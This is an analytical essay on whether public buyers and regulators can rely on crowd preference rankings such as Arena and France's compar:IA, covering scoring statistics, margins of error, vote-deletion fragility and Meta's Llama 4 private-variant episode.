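# Should regulators and procurers rely on crowd preference rankings of AI models?

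## How crowd preference rankings work, and the case for using them

A crowd preference ranking orders AI models using many people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. Most other tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, ask a fixed set of questions and check the model's answers against an answer key. A crowd preference ranking has no answer key, so a model rises when people prefer its answers to those of its rivals, for whatever reason.

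The largest such ranking is Arena, a website where anyone can question AI models for free and vote on the replies. AI companies cite their places on it, and the French government runs its own ranking. Officials therefore face the question of whether such rankings can serve as evidence when a public body buys a model, approves one for release, or decides which models a law covers.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024 in the project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*. The site had become LMArena by April 2025, when the team announced that it would form a company. In January 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*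 (2026). It shortened its name to Arena the same month. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026).

### One vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt of their own. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor picks one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. In the design that Chiang and colleagues described, a visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair until they prefer one. The names appear after the vote. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes those votes from the ranking, along with any vote cast after the names are revealed.

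Arena then discards some votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter for frequently repeated prompts removes around 10% of all votes. Another filter catches conversations in which the user tried to make the models identify themselves, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting looks statistically anomalous.

### From votes to scores

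Arena converts the remaining votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between pairs. It gives each AI model a single score, and the score gap between two models fixes the share of votes that each should win against the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the two models' scores. If A is 10 points higher than B, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025. Ten to that power is 0.944, and 1/1.944 is 0.514, so the formula gives the higher-scoring model 51.4% of the votes. A 50-point lead gives it 57.1%, a 100-point lead gives it 64.0%, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one.

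Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions would stay the same. A score of 1,500 therefore cannot serve as a pass mark without some further reference point.

A computer uses the formula in reverse to estimate the scores from the votes. If A won 60 of 100 votes against B and there were no other models, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be about 70 points. With hundreds of models, the computer searches for the set of scores that makes all the votes most probable. Two models that were never compared directly still get comparable scores through the opponents they share.

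This works less well when some models have far more votes than others. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which the Bradley–Terry model was accurate only if each model had the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could rank higher than it should. In July 2025, Arena adopted an improved weighting scheme that counts rare pairings more heavily. The scheme corrects for the imbalance and widens the margins of error, but new models still have fewer votes.

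The single score also hides differences between tasks. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations, equivalent to gaps of roughly 590 and 23 points on the 400-point scale. An overall score averages across whatever mix of topics visitors bring. Since November 2025, Arena has also published separate rankings by occupation, including one for legal and government work, which public buyers have more reason to consult than the overall ranking.

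### Ties and style control

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. Arena's founders treated a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). Older statistical models instead add a threshold, so that a judge calls a tie when two answers differ by too little to tell apart. Ameli and colleagues found that these models missed the observed ties by more than 10%, and that letting the threshold vary from pair to pair cut the error by two orders of magnitude.

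How ties are treated affects the size of the gaps between models. In its text ranking of 18 November 2026, Arena listed 20,779 votes for the second-placed model, but only 15,792 in the version without ties, so ties made up about a quarter. Leaving them out increased the first-placed Google model's lead over the 20th-placed model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 39 points to 49. The Google model's predicted share of votes against the Moonshot model rises only from 55.6% to 57.0%, but if a tender required a 40-point lead, the Google model would meet it only with ties left out.

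Another distortion is that voters tend to favour long answers with headings, bold type and bullet points, so a model can gain votes without being more accurate. Style control adjusts for this. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four measurements to the calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra words count for much more between two short replies than between two long ones. The calculation then estimates how many votes each feature attracts and removes that effect from the models' scores.

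Length mattered most. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues noted that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so their adjustment can wrongly attribute the improvement to length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also uses the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts for length and formatting, and adds a correction for loading time.

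### From scores to places

Every score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. Since November 2025, Arena's table has shown two rankings based on these scores and intervals. The first is the model's rank by score alone, with no ties. The second is a rank interval, which Arena calls "rank spread", running from the best place the model could hold to the worst.

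Arena calculates a model's best rank by counting the models whose entire score interval lies above that model's interval, then adding one. It calculates the worst rank by counting every other model whose interval extends above the bottom of that model's interval, then adding one. In the November 2026 table, the leader scored 1526, plus or minus 10, so its interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No model's interval lay entirely above that, and two others extended above 1516, with upper limits of 1527 and 1517, so the leader's rank interval was 1 to 3.

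Rank intervals are wider further down the ranking. The model in 20th place had 41,402 votes and an interval of 11 to 32, while the one in 24th place had 3,995 votes and an interval of 9 to 50. A buyer applying a rule that favoured "a top-ten model" could not have told from that interval whether the 24th-place model qualified. The number of votes needed to separate two models depends on the gap between them, and runs into the thousands when the gap is small.

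Some entries may not be based on human votes. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which are automatic ratings used while human votes accumulate. Anyone who cites a model's rank should check which kind of score it is based on.

### What the evidence has to show

An agency that buys a model needs to show that the model will do the agency's work well at a competitive price. A ranking is at least the right kind of evidence, because the buyer and the voters are both comparing models. But the voters' prompts may not resemble the agency's tasks. A losing bidder may also contest the award, so the agency needs evidence that others can inspect.

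Licensing, which requires official approval before a model's release or use, instead depends on whether the model is safe enough. Knowing that people prefer the model to others helps the regulator little, because every model in the top fifty might pass a sensible safety test, or every one might fail. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

Lawmakers use thresholds to decide which models or developers have extra duties. Some laws use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations used in training. A threshold should track the danger that the law addresses, and developers need to know in advance which side of it they fall on. A threshold based on ranking meets the second requirement poorly, because an unchanged model drops whenever a competitor releases a better one.

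### The case in favour

Defenders of rankings point out that a high benchmark score may reflect memory, because test questions end up in the internet text that developers use to train models. Arena's visitors, by contrast, keep writing new prompts. In 2025 Arena said that around 70% of prompts each month were new and argued that no model could plan for them, "no matter how many variants or evaluations are run". The prompts are also varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which held 1% of the total. This is a good answer to the worry about memorised test questions, but developers can still prepare for the test by learning what sort of answer voters enjoy.

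Blinding is another advantage of crowd rankings. Voters who do not know which company produced an answer cannot reward a famous name, and few sales demonstrations give buyers that protection. Arena has also looked for subtler biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from some conversations that had started as ordinary chats with one model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to its calculation for each bias. The large number of votes made both biases detectable, and a panel of a few dozen evaluators would probably have missed them.

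Collecting tens of thousands of votes also means that one person's careless vote hardly matters, provided that the carelessness is random. Errors that most voters share do not cancel out, however many people vote.

The ranking is also free for officials to read, and Arena does not pay its voters. Expert judgment is slower. The graduate students who checked a sample of votes for Chiang and colleagues needed three to five minutes for each one. AI judges are quick and cheap, but Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

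Defenders also stress that vendors don't set the questions or mark the answers. In December 2025 Arena published the code that computes its rankings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Its commitment to share data has become vaguer. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mentions "a fraction of the data collected", though it still says that anyone can audit the results. Even if Arena is independent of each vendor, it is not fully independent of the industry, because it earns money by selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

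Some outside evidence supports the idea that votes respond to quality. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to estimate what users gain from better models. Improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and for 71% in coding. Much of what public servants might ask of a model, such as a clearer letter to a citizen, also has no answer key, and for these tasks a reader's preference is close to what the buyer wants to know.

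### How crowd votes compare with expert judgment

In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues tested the voters directly. They randomly drew 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model, had faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and unlabelled answers to Berkeley graduate students, whom they called experts, and asked the students to check the facts with a search engine before choosing. The crowd agreed with the experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases for one pair of models and 79.4% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

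Those percentages make the voters look somewhat better than they are. GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings, and two judges who each prefer it more than three-quarters of the time will often agree by chance. The bracketed figures in the table are rough estimates of how often that would happen, based on the paper's win rates and assuming for simplicity that every verdict was a win or a loss.

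| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% (74.6%) | 77.8% (73.0%) | 89.8% (79.1%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% (67.1%) | 83.1% (70.7%) | 79.4% (75.6%) |

In one case the crowd agreed with an expert slightly less often than chance would produce, and in the best case it agreed about 12 percentage points more often than chance. A single vote is therefore a weak guide to what a careful reader would choose. The vote totals are more reliable. Voters and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B by a wide margin, though the experts' margin was wider. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the contests with the crowd and 89.4% and 86.9% with the experts, which makes its lead among experts 75 to 115 points larger on the 400-point scale. If voters understate differences in this way, a small gap in the ranking might hide a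 larger gap in accuracy. The test could not show whether the crowd and experts would agree on the order of two closely matched models, which is the choice a buyer usually faces.

Later checks have focused on factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that factual errors counted against an answer less than brevity or bad grammar did. Asking for a separate verdict on accuracy improved AI evaluators' judgments but made no significant difference to the crowd's.

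Arena itself ran the largest check of accuracy. In July 2026 it used AI agents to search the web and estimate the probability that each of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles passed this check. Accuracy varied slightly by field and was lowest in legal and government tasks. The models voters preferred were only slightly more likely to be the accurate ones, and Arena described preference and accuracy as largely independent. The agents can also make mistakes, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a 25% weight, but its default ranking still uses preference alone.

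## The French government's ranking and the size of gap that votes can detect

In October 2024 the French government opened compar:IA, a website where visitors question two unnamed AI models and say which answer they prefer. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's central digital directorate, run the site. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the project's own team, it began as an attempt to give developers more French-language training data without infringing copyright. It also aims to teach the public about AI. Its stated aims do not include choosing models for the state.

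The ranking followed in November 2025, with weekly updates. PEReN, a state centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, helped to develop the method. The team and PEReN chose the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses, because a simple win rate would have ignored the strength of each model's opponents and given a perfect score to a model that won its only three contests. They apply it to votes on whole conversations and to reactions to single messages. Despite PEReN's involvement, compar:IA's ranking page, *From votes to a leaderboard*, states that the ranking is "not intended to be an official recommendation" and that it reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

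### The voters and the vote totals

Visitors to compar:IA need no account, and the site does not ask for their age, occupation or region. Voters are self-selected, and Termignon and colleagues expect them to be more interested in AI than the general public. About 89% of the data is in French. Many voters are pupils or students. Science, technology and education together make up 32% of the topics, and Pix, a national platform for testing digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA through the course in 2026.

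Voters also know that the state may publish their prompts, so they tend to avoid confidential work. The data therefore include few prompts about law, healthcare and internal administration, and the team warns that the ranking may not reflect how models perform in professional use. It has proposed separate arenas with controlled groups of users, including one for public administration. An agency could learn more from that arena than from the current ranking.

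The project's vote totals differ. Termignon and colleagues reported more than 250,000 votes in February 2026, a figure that probably includes reactions. In mid-June, the compar:IA home page showed 226,277 votes and a goal of 300,000. The published files, listed in the Ministère de la Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*, held about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions that month.

The ranking table of 16 June 2026 gives the most useful total for judging the ranking. Its vote column adds up to about 293,000 for 112 models. If that column counts each comparison once for each of its two models, the table is based on about 147,000 comparisons, close to the number of published votes.

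### The dispute over Mistral's first place

Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral AI, was first when the ranking appeared, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. *Popularité, biais et souveraineté*, published by the French AI school aivancity on 17 November 2025, reported wide interest in the ranking and significant criticism of it. The school questioned whether users' votes can measure a model's quality, and found the exercise more notable for public participation than for rigour.

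The team behind the ranking concedes much of this. According to a summary of the launch post in Plushcap's *Classement compar:IA*, the team does not claim that the ranking identifies the best model and says it should complement factual and technical tests. Termignon and colleagues later called it "indicative rather than definitive".

A state ranking with a national company in first place also invites suspicion of favouritism. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) is a separate agreement with DINUM, which helps to run compar:IA, for a trial of Mistral Medium across government. Nothing suggests that the trial affected the ranking. The state can also answer the suspicion with evidence. Voters do not see the models' names before they vote, and sceptics can recalculate the result because the votes are public and code.gouv.fr's *ranking_methods* lists a public repository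 for the ranking method.

Recalculation would not show that voters had good reasons for their choices or that the models competed on equal terms. The openly available models on compar:IA at first ran without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), while commercial models usually had one. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged the open models. Some outside suppliers may also have served compressed versions of models without saying so. More votes do not correct errors of this kind, and the margins of error do not include them.

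By June 2026 another model had taken first place. A commercial Mistral model from August 2025, evidently Medium 3.1, was second. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) lists a deprecation date of 22 May 2026, after which the company directs customers to Medium 3.5. A buyer who consulted the table in June would have seen a model in second place that its maker was already replacing.

### What the June table can separate

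compar:IA publishes a rank interval beside each score, written as places down and places up. The twelfth model's interval, for example, is −26/+11. The leader's is −7/+1, although a leader cannot rise. Eight of the top ten models have an upward figure equal to their own place, which would carry them above first, so the upward figures seem to be one too high. The last column of this table corrects for that.

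| Place | Score | Votes | Published interval | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1153 | 3,320 | −7/+1 | 1 to 8 |
| 2 (Mistral) | 1146 | 5,604 | −7/+2 | 1 to 9 |
| 9 | 1119 | 6,362 | −17/+7 | 3 to 26 |
| 12 | 1109 | 499 | −26/+11 | 2 to 38 |
| 104 | 824 | 2,297 | −2/+2 | 103 to 106 |

The twelfth model has a wide interval partly because it has only 499 votes. The ninth has more than twelve times as many, but its interval still covers 24 places because only 29 points separate the seventh model from the 27th, so a small error in a score moves a model past many others. Few models have scores close to that of the 104th, so 2,297 votes are enough to determine its rank almost exactly.

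Suppose a tender gave extra marks to any model in the top ten. Only the first two models have intervals entirely within the top ten, while 28 have intervals that overlap it. The rule would reward eight models whose top-ten place is uncertain and leave out 18 others that might belong there.

### How many votes a gap needs

The number of votes needed to separate two models follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that n people compare two nearly equal models directly and that nobody calls a tie. Each vote then behaves like a coin toss, and a model's share of the votes has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of 0.5/√n. Near a gap of zero, each point of score changes the predicted share by about 0.144 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives the standard error of the score gap:

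0.5/√n ÷ 0.00144 ≈ 347/√n points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 681/√n points. It excludes zero when n exceeds (681/gap)².

| Score gap | Predicted vote share of the better model | Comparisons for the interval to exclude zero | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% | 9,460 | 19,300 |
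| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 185 | 380 |

The figures in the last column are larger because chance can make the measured gap smaller than the true one, as well as larger. If the true gap is 7 points, about half of all samples will show a smaller one, so the difference would go undetected about half the time in a ranking with 9,460 comparisons. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes.

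The 7-point gap is between compar:IA's leader and the Mistral model. The leader had 3,320 votes against all its opponents combined, about a third of what a direct test against Mistral's model would need. More votes would eventually settle the order, but if the gap stayed the same, voters would still split 51 to 49, and a buyer would have little reason to pay more for that difference.

### Indirect comparisons, ties and repeat voters

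Direct comparisons make up only a small part of the evidence about any two models. The 112 models form 6,216 possible pairs, so compar:IA has about 24 comparisons per pair on average. Alone, 24 votes would give a margin of error of about 139 points.

The ranking does much better than that because it also uses results against shared opponents. This evidence is weaker than a direct contest, because the errors add up: 100 votes between models A and C and another 100 between C and B fix the gap between A and B only as well as 50 direct votes. But each model has many opponents. If the opponents' own scores are well established and most contests are close, the standard error of the gap is roughly:

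347 × √(1/votes for A + 1/votes for B)

For the leader and the Mistral model, this gives a standard error of 7.6 points, so the gap between them is 7 points, plus or minus about 15 at 95% confidence. Separating the two models this way would take almost 19,000 votes for each.

These figures assume that compar:IA uses Arena's 400-point scale, although its ranking page does not specify the scale. The published intervals fit that assumption. That scale and Arena's rule for overlapping intervals give the leader a rank range of 1 to 6 and the twelfth model 2 to 36, slightly narrower than the published ranges of 1 to 8 and 2 to 38.

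When one model is expected to win 90% of the time, a vote provides only about a third as much information as a vote between equally strong models, and compar:IA still counts thousands of votes for old, weak models. Indirect comparison also assumes that a single score describes how a model performs against every opponent. If A beat C mainly on poems and C beat B mainly on mathematics, it might be wrong to conclude that A is better than B.

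The number of votes per model also varies widely, from 65 to 7,937. In the University of Michigan comparison of ranking methods, Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, tended to give the most consistent results when some models had many more votes than others.

Ties increase the number of votes needed. If a quarter of votes are ties, for example, detecting a 7-point gap takes about 12,600 votes, including 9,460 that aren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model does not avoid the need for these extra votes, because it reduces the chance error by about 13% but shrinks the gap between the two models' vote shares by 25%.

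Repeat voters make the margins of error too small, because the calculation treats every vote as an independent opinion. Someone who likes short answers will express that same taste in each of their ten votes. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between one person's votes. With ten votes each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the ranking needs 45% more votes for the same precision.

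compar:IA cannot easily make this correction, since it keeps only short-term session identifiers. It had recorded more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026, so the average visitor cast less than one vote, but an average can conceal a small group of frequent voters. Classrooms create a similar problem. The team offers a workshop format in which participants discuss the models' answers together, and 30 students who have just talked over the same two answers do not supply 30 independent opinions.

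### When two votes decide first place

Even a correct margin of error does not show how easily deleting a few votes could change the top of a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how few deletions that would take in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Their question applies even when every vote is honest, and deliberate rigging is a separate threat.

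They used sets of votes that Arena had released, the largest containing 57,477. For each set, they calculated the models' scores and picked pairs on either side of a cut-off, such as first and second place, starting with the closest pair. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the higher one ahead, and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirmed every reversal they reported, but the search can miss others.

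In the largest set, deleting two votes changed the leader. Two versions of GPT-4 held first and second place, and both deleted votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Upsets like these matter more than ordinary votes because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the prediction. If an AI model has a 90% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its score nine times as hard as a victory does.

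Huang and colleagues then repeated the test on rankings that allow for uncertainty. These rankings use Arena's rule for a model's best rank, so several models can share first place. The last column shows how many deletions changed which models were in first place.

| Ranking | Votes | Deletions that changed the top-scoring model | Deletions that changed the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|
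| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Using intervals usually made the result more robust, but not for web search, where another model could tie for first once its interval overlapped the leader's. MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, was by far the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of the judges and the carefully prepared questions. But MT-bench had only six models, and Huang and colleagues also found that rankings with larger gaps are harder to overturn. The comparison therefore does not show that replacing the crowd with experts would make a close ranking more stable.

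The two-vote result is less damaging than it sounds. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one surprising defeat raises the score by roughly 0.15 points. The lead that two deletions reversed was therefore probably a fraction of a point, and a sensible reader of the intervals would already have considered the two models tied. Similarly, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to swap the top two teams. The 29-vote result is harder to dismiss, because the ranking in that test already treated models with overlapping intervals as tied.

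An interval measures how much the scores would vary if the site collected a fresh set of votes in the same way, so it does not reveal this weakness. Random variation affects votes that helped a model along with votes that hurt it, and most of the effects cancel out. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by deleting a random 1% of the largest set, about 575 votes. They did this 100 times, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of the trials. In the other sets, the leader never changed. Targeted deletion removes only votes that favour one side, so their effects add up.

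This fragility matters most when an official rule turns a small difference in score into a large difference in outcome. A losing bidder could ask why a handful of eccentric votes should decide a contract. The operator's routine choices about which votes to keep might also change a close result. For instance, compar:IA withholds about 5% of conversations and their votes from publication because the conversations seem to contain personal data. The effect should be closer to that of random deletion than targeted deletion, unless some models do unusually well or badly in personal conversations.

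An agency can limit the problem by treating models as equal when the gap between them is smaller than the margin of error. That rule still has a cutoff, but the agency can test it in advance. Huang and colleagues' check took less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes on an ordinary personal computer. Because compar:IA's votes are public, an agency could run the check before writing a tender, and a losing bidder could run it afterwards.

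## Llama 4 and rankings of models that were never released

A ranking's margin of error applies to the model people voted on, which may not be the model the developer releases. In April 2025, the two turned out to be different for Llama 4, Meta's family of openly available models.

### The April 2025 episode

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in *llama 4* by the software developer Willison, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That version was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. Its score put it in second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena that appeared later that month.

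Arena responded within three days, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and promised to rank the downloadable one. In those battles, the experimental version consistently gave the long, heavily formatted answers that voters tend to favour, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

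Meta told the news site The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena did not expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not told readers that the result was for a different model from the one they could download.

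By 11 April Arena had added the downloadable Maverick, and a user found it in 32nd place, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A buyer who relied on Meta's announcement to choose a top-ten model would have ended up with one ranked far lower. More votes would not have helped, because they would only have made the experimental version's ranking more precise.

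### Private variants and unequal data

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had tested on Arena. Voters see such private variants under code names, and the developer sees the scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025 alone. Meta had another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 private variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

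Most of the study's authors work for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models Arena ranks. They started it after noticing in late 2024 that Arena seemed to show one of their models less often than commercial rivals. When they asked why, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. The Decoder noted that Cohere may itself be disadvantaged by the practices it criticised. Arena's own policies nonetheless confirm the central facts, that developers may test several variants and see the results privately.

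The study covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. These answers can be wrong, but Arena did not dispute the count of 27.

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep every prompt the model receives. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and the 41 models with fully open-source licences together received 8.9%.

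Arena's choice of which models to show added to the imbalance. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small developer, exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort scores as well as access to data. English prompts fell from more than 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a score based on an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the rest.

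To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
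|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 points on the 400-point scale, yet the MMLU score fell slightly. The training made the model better at Arena-style questions without adding to its general knowledge. Arena's prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappearing word for word in January. A developer who has one month's prompts therefore has a good idea of what the next month's will look like.

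### How choosing the best score inflates it

Private testing can raise a published score even if the developer learns nothing from the data. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of the same model, all with a true score of 1400, and each receives 3,000 votes against well-established opponents. The standard error of each score is then about 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points. The developer publishes only the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the true score, so the published score will be about 1413.

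All the votes in this example are honest, and readers can't tell from the published margin of error that 26 other scores exist. The 13-point inflation is a third of the gap between first and 20th place in Arena's text ranking of November 2026. If each copy received only 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the inflation would be about 22 points.

The first few variants contribute most of the effect. The best score among three copies is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, among ten 1.54 and among fifty 2.25. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. In the example above, that limit would still leave about 5 of the 13 points, which is why they also wanted Arena to publish every variant's score.

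"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a small test on Arena in which two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary chance. A developer free to choose which score to publish would still choose 1069.

In practice, variants usually differ. If s is the standard error of each score and t is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The best of 27 will on average be twice that far above the average variant, and a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of its lead will be real. With 3,000 votes per variant, this gives:

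| Standard deviation of true scores | Measured lead of the best variant | Real part | Part due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, luck matters less and the developer gains more from choosing among them. Cohere's second test gives a rough idea of how much they might differ. Two release candidates of its larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

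If a model's lead is real, new votes will confirm it, even if the lead comes from longer answers with more emoticons. A public body may have no use for such answers.

### Arena's reply and the authors' answers

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not deny that developers tested private variants, but argued that this did little harm and that several of the paper's figures were wrong.

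Arena objected mainly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. It said the figure came from a simulation that used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the method above gives for 50 identical copies. The current version of the paper simulates battles and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives about 100 points for ten variants.

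Much of this disagreement is about what to count. If testing 20 variants produces a 50-point gain, the variants' measured scores would have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, nearly all of that spread would reflect real differences in how much voters like them. Arena's 11-point figure appears to cover only luck, whereas the 50-point figure also includes the benefit of picking the variant that voters like best. Arena considers that benefit legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument works if the developer then releases that model and if "best" means the same to voters and buyers, but neither condition is safe to assume after Llama 4.

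Arena also said that the selection bias quickly disappears as fresh votes arrive, but how fast it shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If Arena keeps the 3,000 votes that led to a variant's selection and adds 3,000 new ones, half the original inflation remains.

Arena objected that the paper had reported the results for the identical copies without their margins of error, which overlapped. The current version includes them. Because the margins overlap, the test is not evidence of a fault in Arena's measurements, but a developer can exploit ordinary chance error just as well as a fault.

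Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had submitted no private variants before it began the experiments for their study. In the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that some developers had not known this.

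The dispute over open models has mostly been resolved. Arena complained that the paper put their share of the data at 8.8% instead of 40.9% because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. The current version counts open-weight models as well, for a combined share of 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That is sensible for a free chat site, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

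Arena had a stronger objection to the training experiment, which used an AI judge, GPT-4o, instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. Even with that correlation, a model trained on Arena data might not gain as much with human voters as it did with GPT-4o. The experiment makes it plausible that access to the data helps, but the 200-point gain should not be read as a gain in Arena score.

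### What Arena has changed since

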